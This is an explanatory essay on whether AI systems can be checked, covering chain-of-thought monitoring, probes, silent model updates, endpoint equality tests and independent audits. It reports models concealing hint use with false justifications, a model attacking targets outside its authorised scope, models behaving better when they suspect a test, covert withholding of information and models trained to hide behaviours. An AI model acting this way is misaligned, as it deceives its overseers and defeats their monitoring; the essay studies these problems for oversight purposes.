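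Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) looked for such shortcuts by planting hints in multiple-choice questions. A hint might be an answer the user appears to favour, or one hidden in the question's metadata. If a hint changes the model's answer, a faithful account should mention it. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Unfaithful accounts tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a longer explanation is not necessarily more trustworthy.

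Training can make the problem worse. In another of Anthropic's experiments, researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time. Instead, they often wrote false justifications for the wrong answers, according to a news report in Exame, *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

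Young repeated the basic hint test on 12 models that anyone can download. Each model mentioned the hint in between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of cases, and training method and model family predicted this rate better than size did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the reasoning with the final answers in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced a model. In 55.4 per cent of them, only the reasoning mentioned the hint, and in 11.8 per cent neither did. A user or monitor that sees only final answers would therefore miss the hint's influence in most of these cases.

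These percentages depend heavily on how researchers count. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares Anthropic's 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 with its own results of 74.8 and 94.8 per cent from two classifiers. A classifier may count any mention of a hint, or only text that treats the hint as a reason for the answer. Exame describes research by Zaman and Srivastava showing that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the accounts that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. The higher figures from 2026 are therefore not evidence that models have become more faithful since 2025.

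### Why unfaithful text can still be useful

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning text can help a monitor detect misbehaviour without fully explaining how the model reached its answer, as long as the text contains clues when something is wrong. The paper accepts that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and recommends that developers read reasoning text alongside other safety methods.

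Difficult tasks make monitoring easier, because a model that has to write out its steps to solve a problem gives a monitor more to read. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measured whether a person could follow a model's written reasoning and whether it contained all the steps needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored highly on challenging benchmarks, but they warn that these scores are weak evidence about models that are deliberately evasive.

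How often the text mentions harmful influences matters most. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles. Its reasoning mentioned 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. That is a poor result by an ordinary measure of faithfulness, but a monitor looking for harm would have caught most of the harmful hints.

A model's written reasoning can also help investigators understand an action they have already found. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Astra worked on simulated security exercises and sometimes attacked targets outside its authorised scope. In a subset of runs where such attacks were especially likely, Astra always discussed the scope in its reasoning. This makes it less likely that the model had overlooked the limits, as an investigator might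 have concluded from its actions alone. The reasoning also shows that Astra often considered whether the exercise was a simulation, so it might have acted differently on a real network.

### Reasoning text is becoming less informative

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that Astra's misbehaviour was harder to detect from its reasoning than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tests described in the system card, Astra carried out tasks and a second model, the monitor, answered questions about what it had done, such as whether a planted hint had changed its answer or whether it had cheated on a coding task. The monitor was given only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and outputs, or everything. Its score combined the share of cases it caught when the behaviour had occurred with the share it correctly passed when it had not.

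The monitor generally did worse with Astra's reasoning than with Sol's, mostly because Astra wrote less, sometimes almost nothing, and so left out evidence the monitor needed. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more, but not in every test. In one set of health questions, changes to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that seemed unrelated to those changes. Even so, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions.

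A model's reasoning can become less informative without its behaviour getting worse. OpenAI's other tests found that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions, and much of the evidence that Astra could escape detection came from tests that instructed it to try. But if future models show similar declines, OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

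In a later test by the AI Security Institute, a monitor performed worse when it was also given the reasoning. Exame reports that a newer OpenAI model reviewed records of simulated work in which Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19 per cent of the violations when given only the actions and 51 per cent when also given the full reasoning. OpenAI's account does not include the number of records or a cause. A plausible justification may have led the monitor to accept actions it would otherwise have flagged. A sensible precaution would be to have one monitor judge the actions before another reads the reasoning, though this would cost more and could raise more false alarms.

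The decline may well continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some kinds of training gave models more control over what they wrote. The paper predicts that reasoning text will become harder to monitor as models grow more capable, although it calls its two measures imperfect proxies. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) also reported that several properties that make systems easier to monitor were weakening in the institute's pre-release tests.

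A model's design may also affect whether people can read its reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which repeat some of the model's internal processing before producing the next piece of text. The safety experts it interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the approach until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

### Looking inside the model

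As a language model works, it represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. These may contain information that the written reasoning omits. A common way to look for it is to train a small classifier, called a probe. Researchers collect activations from examples with and without some property, such as a false statement, and fit weights that separate the two groups:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

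Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are the fitted weights, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the property is present. A high $p$ shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the model uses it. Researchers can test whether the model uses it by strengthening or suppressing the relevant pattern and checking whether the output changes.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes patterns inside a release candidate that were associated with recognising artificial test scenarios. When researchers suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. This suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on signs that it was being tested. If so, the test results could overstate how well it would behave in ordinary use. Internal analysis also helped teams find an objective that colleagues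 had planted in a model for an audit exercise.

Written reasoning can reveal the same problem, but only if the model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. In a November 2026 study described by Exame, OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they might be in a test. Depending on the model, they did so in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one test and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real coding sessions it analysed. Analysis of a model's internals could in principle detect suspicion that the model doesn't write down.

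Finding a suspicious pattern is much stronger evidence than finding none. A probe tests only for the property it was trained to detect, so it cannot rule out a fault that nobody has thought of. The concept-based method that Adebayo and colleagues tested, which also works on internal activity, has the same weakness. It detected a model's reliance on the tag or the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but when they tested only for ordinary medical concepts, the results for the defective and sound models were statistically indistinguishable. The method struggled to detect reliance on the blurred background even when they tested for it directly.

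Those were small image models. Today's tools are more powerful, but researchers still cannot explain everything that happens inside a large language model. OpenAI is still investigating alternatives to reading a model's reasoning, including activation monitoring, according to its system card for Astra.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including systems for triaging emergency patients. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. If they ask, the deployer has to explain clearly and meaningfully what role the system played in the decision and what the main elements of the decision were.

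The EU's data protection law contains a related right, which the Court of Justice interpreted in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). After an automated credit check, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the agency claimed that some of the information was a trade secret, it had to give that information to the regulator or court, which would weigh the competing interests.

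The court's suggestion resembles the direct testing that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. It could expose a mistake in one person's case, such as a debt that belongs to somebody else, but it would seldom reveal a pattern. The hospital's failing system misplaces 20 in every 100 urgent patients, only twice as many as a system that just meets the specification, so a single misplaced patient is weak evidence that the system is failing. The explanation for the error could also be the same under either system, for example that a normal temperature lowered the score.

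Patients who never learn that the system misjudged them are also unlikely to ask for an explanation. Both rights belong to individuals, and neither requires anyone to compare the explanations that different people receive. Someone who collected the explanations might notice the pattern, but the hospital could find it more easily from its own breakdown of missed patients.

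## Can outsiders check that the deployed system is the one that was evaluated?

The invented hospital's test results apply to the ward only if the ward runs the version of the triage system that the testers evaluated. Regulators and buyers likewise rely on AI companies' published safety evaluations as evidence about the product in use. An auditor with access to a company's internal systems could compare the evaluated version with the deployed one, but most outsiders see only documents and answers.

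### How the two versions come apart

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the possible changes into three layers. A provider may change the model itself by adjusting its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or quantising them (storing them less precisely so that the model costs less to run). It may change the instructions, safety filters, search sources, tools or routing around the model. At the surface, where people use the model, the provider's chatbot may run a different version from the one it offers to programmers.

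A deployed system can change in important ways without any change to the underlying model. Three times in 2025, people on the social network X used a version of the chatbot Grok with altered instructions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the changes were blamed on rogue employees in two cases and a bad update in the third. Even an accurate evaluation of the underlying model could have given those users little information about the chatbot they were using.

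The model behind a product name can also change. Since May 2024, programmers have been able to request a model called deepseek-chat from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases under that name over 19 months. DeepSeek recorded them in its release notes, but a program that kept requesting deepseek-chat received a succession of different models without any change to its own code. An evaluation of deepseek-chat is therefore hard to interpret unless it is dated.

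Many customers use a model through a host, a company that runs other developers' models, and hosts introduce more differences. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not. Amazon's retirement date for Claude 3 Haiku was 143 days later than Anthropic's.

### What companies disclose

Abraham and Bucknall built a Silent Updates Scorecard to measure how much outsiders can find out. It covers seven hosts and nine providers that offer their own models. The main part has 29 questions, such as whether a customer can request a fixed version and whether the public list of changes covers behaviour as well as new products. Hosts have four questions of their own.

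One person scored all nine providers from public documents and ordinary customer access. A co-author audited the evidence for each score but did not score the providers independently, so nobody knows how closely two raters would agree. Scores ranged from 8 points for Meta to 23 for OpenAI out of a maximum of 37, with an average of 44.4 per cent, but the individual answers are more informative than these totals.

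| What the provider offers | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Versions or dates in model names | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| A documented way to request a fixed version | 5 |
| A list showing which version each general name now points to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1 |
| A way to link an answer to the evaluation of the version that produced it | 0 |

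OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Programmers request versions with names like "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report does not specify which of these produced the results. Anthropic is the only provider that names a fixed version, but some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

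Even when a provider gives an exact version name, outsiders have to trust that it matches the system being served. The host Replicate comes closest to solving this problem. It labels each version with a content hash, a short code computed from the version's contents that changes if the contents change. An evaluator can record the code and request the same version later, but still has to trust Replicate to run that version. Abraham and Bucknall reasonably conclude that companies could link evaluations to versions much more closely than they do. They also stress that a low score is not evidence of misconduct, because a company with a low score may be serving exactly what it evaluated.

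*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a broader survey, found similar gaps. It gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclose about building, releasing and distributing their main models. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. The topics companies disclosed least about included how people use the models after release and how that use affects the economy.

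The fall is hard to interpret because the team had changed both the questions and the set of companies. Still, most companies that appeared in both years scored lower the second time, and some no longer published information they had disclosed before. A company's rank also depends heavily on the questions. OpenAI has the most points on the Scorecard but came second to last among the six companies that have appeared in every edition of the Index.

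### When should a change require disclosure?

Rules on AI often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without clearly defining one. Abraham and Bucknall propose three more specific triggers:

- A capability trigger applies when a change moves test scores past a threshold, significantly alters what the model refuses to do, or introduces a dangerous ability. The provider must then repeat the full evaluation.
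- A drift trigger applies when answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift by more than a set amount. The provider must then update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies when the provider changes a part such as the instructions, a filter or the routing. The provider must then disclose the change within a fixed period.

The component trigger would probably have helped most with the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026. With a dated public log, users could have compared the date their problems started with the dates of the two deliberate product changes. The log would have helped less with the bug, which nobody knew about.

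Any thresholds would be judgement calls, and the paper's are only illustrations. Providers could tune their systems to the fixed prompts while behaviour on other prompts drifted. Rotating the prompts or keeping them secret would reduce this risk but not remove it. The triggers suit models that a provider runs itself better than models that anyone can download and modify. They also depend on the provider to report its changes, unless outsiders can test for them.

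Contracts can hinder such tests. Six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking, either directly or through broad bans on competitive use. Cohere, which has the second-highest score on the Scorecard, explicitly prohibits it. Abraham and Bucknall therefore also propose legal protection for people who test in good faith for research, auditing or governance.

### Comparing two sets of answers

The drift tests described earlier compare two samples of a number such as age. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) do the same with text in *Model Equality Testing*. They send the same prompts to a reference copy of a model and to an endpoint, the online address where a company serves the model to other programs. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give two different answers to one prompt. The test therefore estimates whether the two sets of answers come from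 the same distribution, meaning that any given answer is as likely to come from the endpoint as from the reference copy.

The test needs a measure of how similar two answers are. Exact matches are too rare to be useful in long answers, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or piece of a word) or the same character. They then calculate, for each prompt, a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

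$$D = E[k(a,a')] + E[k(b,b')] - 2E[k(a,b)]$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are two answers from the reference, $b$ and $b'$ are two from the endpoint, $k$ is the number of positions where two answers match, and $E$ is the average over many pairs. $D$ is above zero if answers from the same source match more often than answers from different sources.

Suppose the prompt asks for a colour. The reference answers "red" half the time and "blue" half the time, while the endpoint answers "red" 90 per cent of the time and "blue" 10 per cent. Two reference answers match with probability 0.50, two endpoint answers match with probability 0.82, and a reference answer matches an endpoint answer with probability 0.50. The distance is the sum of the first two probabilities minus twice the third, or 0.50 + 0.82 − 1.00 = 0.32. It would be zero if the two distributions were identical.

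The measured distance between two sets of answers is seldom exactly zero, even when they come from identical models. To allow for this, the tester can pool the answers, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate the distance. Repeating this many times shows how large a distance chance alone produces, so the tester can set a threshold for an alarm, as in a drift test.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4 per cent chance of detecting that a model had been quantised or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern in its choice of words). It detected the mildest form of quantisation much less often. It could usually detect further training, even when the training data was computer code and the prompts came from Wikipedia.

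"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests, run in summer 2024, of 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights, where fewer than one would be expected by chance at the strict threshold used. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and the answers from one differed from those of the model it claimed to serve about as much as that model's answers differed from those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Every endpoint passed at Together AI, which the paper discloses was co-founded by Percy Liang, one of its co-authors.

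Outsiders have no reference copy of a closed model such as GPT-5, so they can compare the endpoint's answers only with its earlier answers or with those of another service that claims to offer the same model. If the provider changed the model after the evaluation but before outsiders collected their first sample, every later comparison could pass. Outsiders could detect such a change if the evaluator published a large sample of answers collected during the evaluation.

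Passing the test is also weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies it to shadow APIs, services that claim to give access to well-known models, and compares their answers with those of the official versions. One service's supposed GPT-5 failed on mathematics and science questions. But the paper warns that a pass does not certify that a service is honest, because the test covers only the prompts the tester sampled.

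### Cheaper tests for continuous use

At a dollar per audit, checking hundreds of endpoints every hour is expensive. Some services make this cheaper by reporting the log-probability of each likely next token, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a method that sends the single-letter prompt "x" and requests one token in reply. The log-probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the method averages them over repeated requests and uses shuffling to judge whether the averages have moved.

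At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. The cheaper method was also more sensitive in trials on small models. Given one changed and one unchanged model, it scored the changed one higher 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for their test. The cheaper method could detect a single step of further training.

The team then monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with downloadable weights. It found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed any of the changes. When the team asked about earlier cases, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

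Only 23 per cent of the endpoints that the team reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reported log-probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore devised a test that needs only the answers. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. If the two tokens' scores inside the model differ by $d$, and no other token comes close, the probability that the model picks the leader is:

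$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. In an exact tie, $d$ is zero and each token appears half the time. Suppose a small update raises $d$ to 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the leading token's probability rises only to 51 per cent, a change that would take thousands of answers to notice. At 0.01, it rises to 99 per cent, so a prompt that used to produce two different answers now almost always produces the same one.

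On small models, this method performed about as well as Gao and colleagues' test at a thirtieth of the cost. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 commercial endpoints, it found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. In a wider search, the team found suitable prompts on 78 per cent of endpoints. The method failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible.

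A provider could evade such tests by recognising the monitoring prompts and returning stored answers, though discovery would be embarrassing. Ordinary product decisions can also interfere with the tests. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes one-token checks impossible there.

### When a new habit looks like a lost ability

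The results of a test that measures accuracy can mislead, though such a test might seem more useful than one that only detects change. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of the models behind ChatGPT. Asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, GPT-4 was right 97.6 per cent of the time in March and 2.4 per cent in June, while GPT-3.5 improved from 7.4 to 86.8 per cent. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent. Many readers took these results as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

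Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime. They repeated the test with 500 non-primes and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version "not prime". A program that always says "prime" scores 100 per cent on a list of primes and one that always says "not prime" scores zero, but both would score 50 per cent on an equal mix, because neither can recognise a prime. The original test made a change in GPT-4's default answer look like the loss of an ability that it had probably never had.

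The programming result has a similar explanation. In June, GPT-4 put formatting marks around its answers, which stopped the code from running directly. The researchers counted these answers as failures without checking whether the code inside was correct.

The critics' case is convincing, and the two sides are closer than the headlines suggested. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it is very difficult to tell in general whether such models are improving or declining. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the behaviour changed and that such changes can break products built on a model. In their October 2023 slides, they identify the wider difficulty as prompt sensitivity, meaning that a result may reflect the wording of a prompt rather than anything intrinsic to the model.

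### From a change to a deviation

Whether GPT-4's formatting marks were a deviation depends on the standard used to judge them. The prompt asked for "the code only", so the June version broke the user's instruction by adding them. It may still have met OpenAI's aims, since the marks make code easier to read in a chat window. Over the same months, the share of sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered directly fell from 21 to 5 per cent, which probably brought it closer to OpenAI's policy. Comparing answers would detect both changes but would not show which was unwelcome and which was intended.

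The size of a change is also an unreliable guide to its effect. On a set of programming problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the distance between two endpoints' answers and the difference in their accuracy. Log-probability tracking also flagged one endpoint where the tokens had changed but their probabilities had not, which suggests a superficial change in how the service turned tokens into text.

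Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues therefore recommend using their test as a cheap first alarm that prompts a fuller investigation. After such an alarm, the hospital could run the charts from the purchase tests through the system again and compare the results.

But the hospital's actual problem would never set off the alarm. Its patients changed while the model stayed the same, so comparing old and new answers to the same charts would show no difference.

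## Can independent audits find deviation?

An auditor who checked the hypothetical hospital's triage decisions against what later happened to the patients could find the problem that comparing old and new answers would miss. An auditor with a different assignment could do careful work at the same hospital and find nothing wrong.

### What an audit examines

An audit of an organisation examines how people work, such as whether the provider tests each update. An audit of a model tests the model alone, perhaps on old charts. An audit of a system in use examines the whole product with its real users and data. The hospital's triage model would pass a model audit on the original charts. An organisational audit might reveal that staff match scores with outcomes only every six weeks. Of the three, only an audit of the system in use would measure how many urgent patients the system now places wrongly.

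All three kinds of audit exist. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, audited organisations for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participant gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to recur periodically, whether or not anyone releases a new model. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes a model audit in which Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in simulated settings, with some safeguards outside the models switched off.

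Switching off a model's safeguards helps auditors learn what it is inclined or able to do, but customers use the model with its safeguards on. OpenAI (2026) said that outside security tests that lower safeguards measure underlying capability rather than how the public product ordinarily behaves.

Testing the whole product can also reveal faults that an audit of the model without its surrounding software would miss. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. The testers first thought that other protections would stop attackers from exploiting the flaws, but they later got past those protections by combining ordinary software flaws with an attack on the agent.

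### What auditors can see

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access into four levels.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Test sets and hand-written attacks |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | More efficient searches for failures |
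| White-box | Weights, activations and the ability to train the model further | Stronger attacks, study of the model's internals, and searches for dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents, internal test results and details of deployment | Tests aimed at likely weak points, and the means to trace a fault to its source |

When Casper and colleagues published their paper, outside audits of leading commercial models had, as far as the public knew, relied on black-box access and a few documents. They argue that this leaves large gaps. Auditors have to guess which of the many possible inputs matter, and they cannot study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot declines a dangerous request, for example, the model may have refused or a filter may have blocked its answer. If only the filter prevents the answer, the chatbot will start to give it as soon as somebody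 loosens the filter.

Information from outside the model can be more useful to an auditor than the model's weights. A breakdown of the training data by age would show the hospital's auditor that few of the patients were over 75, and the auditor would then know to test the model on older patients first. Reaching the same idea by reading millions of weights would be slow.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system under audit, whereas a document describes what its writer believed about the system. This is compatible with the other paper's argument that rigorous audits should have much more access than this minimum. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* goes too far in claiming that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system would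 behave in practice. They match only if the auditor queries the version that customers use and that version behaves the same way during a test.

Developers worry that giving auditors deeper access could leak their models' weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis on a model without being able to copy it, or having them work in a secure room, with legal duties of confidentiality.

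### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 test cases at random from the requests that real users make and finds no failures. If the system's true failure rate is $p$, the chance of getting 3,000 clean results is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that the auditor cannot rule out at 95 per cent confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx \frac{3}{3000} = \frac{1}{1000}$$

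An auditor who finds no failures in 3,000 tests can set an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. At ten million uses a day, that limit still allows 10,000 failures a day. Lowering it to ten a day would take three million tests without a failure, and judging the answers at two minutes each would take 100,000 hours. A single failure in the original 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

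Random sampling is poor at finding rare failures, some of which are serious. The hospital's fault affects one urgent patient in five, which makes it far too common for random sampling to miss.

Rare failures are often easier to find if the auditor knows where to look. Suppose a system handles 10 million requests a day and always fails on a kind of request that makes up one in 10,000. It would fail 1,000 times a day, yet a random sample of 3,000 requests would include none of these failures about 74 per cent of the time. An auditor who had learned of the problem from a complaint or an engineer would need only one test to find it. Access to documents and staff can therefore help more than a much larger sample.

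### AI systems as auditors

Using an AI system as the auditor makes large numbers of tests affordable. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works on 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

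The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with only an ordinary chat interface. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used another model to write many varied texts, which the target continued outside the usual conversation format. Tools that examine the target's internals did worse than this tool, and one cut the success rate to 22.3 per cent.

That last result may have as much to do with the investigator as with the tools, so it may be weaker evidence against Casper and colleagues' case for white-box access than it seems. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which produced good evidence in separate tests often failed to help the investigator, because it used them too little, could not pick out the useful evidence, or did not form a hypothesis from it. Skilled people might do better with the same tools. Casper and colleagues' case also rests partly on stronger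 attacks and further training, which differ from the internal tools in this comparison.

Success depended heavily on the fault and on how the model had learned it. The investigator reliably found flattery, which shows in ordinary answers. The best tool succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on models that had learned their behaviour by reading documents about it. It helped much less on models that had learned from example conversations, and the benefit largely disappeared after the more effective training against confession. The faults found also varied with the method. Giving the investigator records from Petri, an existing auditing program, lowered its overall success rate to 30.9 per cent, but it then identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the records.

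Even 58 per cent probably overstates how well the investigator would audit real products. It was told to find a planted behaviour, and every model had one, so the success rates don't show how often it would raise a false alarm. In a real audit, nobody would know which of the ten guesses was right, if any, and people would have to follow up each one. However, the investigator was a small model with a limited budget, and stronger models may do better.

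Investigators already depend on AI for parts of their work. In the summer of 2026, researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examined how OpenAI's agents came to attack the company Hugging Face. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers acknowledged that these agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers.

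### When a test is recognisable

The limit of 1 in 1,000 holds only if the system behaves the same way in the auditor's cases as in ordinary use. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, even three million clean results would put no limit on its failure rate outside tests.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports tests run with Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. OpenAI counted how often models deliberately withheld or distorted information that mattered to a task. It then trained the models to read and reason about a rule against doing so, and the rate fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for the model o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

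OpenAI warned that the models' growing ability to recognise evaluations could distort the results. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the models often speculated in their written reasoning that they were in a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed this speculation and rarer when they added it. As with Claude Sonnet 4.5, some of the good behaviour may therefore depend on recognising a test, but these figures don't show how much.

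A company can also make a test unrepresentative. A developer who knows an auditor's tests can tune the system to them, just as with the fixed prompts for detecting drift, and Casper and colleagues point out that this can leave the underlying flaw in place. This need not involve fraud, because engineers will naturally start by fixing the failures on last year's questions.

Auditors therefore have secrets to protect as well. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an outside evaluation works only if the model's owner and the evaluator can each keep some information from the other, and it explores cryptography and special hardware as ways to do this. An auditor could also examine records of ordinary use, which nobody produced for an audit, as the hospital's auditor does by reading last month's charts. For a chatbot, this would mean reading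 customers' conversations, and the privacy controls that hampered Anthropic's engineers in 2025 would hamper an outsider at least as much.

### Compulsory audits of hiring tools

New York City has required audits of one type of AI since July 2023. Local Law 144, described in *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to help choose staff unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer also has to publish information about the audit and notify candidates or employees. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties starting at $500 for a first violation.

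The auditor must be independent and calculate an impact ratio for each race and gender category. The ratio is the category's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any category. If a tool recommends 100 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women for interview, the selection rates are 50 and 40 per cent, so the ratio for women is 0.80.

Some tools give each candidate a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the city's revised rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. In *Local Law 144* (2023), Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, who worked at the company Holistic AI, argue that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores how scores are spread on either side of the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But if 18 of the 20 highest scorers are men and the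 employer interviews only those 20, men are nine times as likely as women to get an interview.

The audit is also narrow. It covers only race, ethnicity and sex, so a tool that rejected everyone over 50 could pass. It compares how often a tool selects people from each group, not whether it selects the right people. And because an audit remains valid for a year, a harmful update made the day after an audit could go unexamined for almost a year.

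Few employers appear to have published audits at first. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), citing research by Groves and colleagues, reports that only 19 audits linked to the law appeared in its first six months. This is a small number for a rule that applies to any company in the world that uses such tools on candidates living in the city. Nobody can calculate how many employers broke the law without knowing how many used a tool it covers. That uncertainty is a weakness, because outsiders can't distinguish an employer who ignores the law from one who has no such tool.

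The law also does little to ensure correction. It requires employers to commission an audit and publish the result, but not to reach any particular ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, although a rejected candidate might use the figure in a discrimination claim under other laws.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

Leading AI developers have no comparable duty to give outsiders access, so they decide what auditors see. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly made a similar pledge, promising evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with the research organisations Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce.

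ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said it would give assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs. The four firms' assignments differ considerably.

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
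| Goodfire | Analyse models' internals during training to find and fix problems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within agreed limits |
| Transluce | Judge the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks; a handful of models; no payment from OpenAI |

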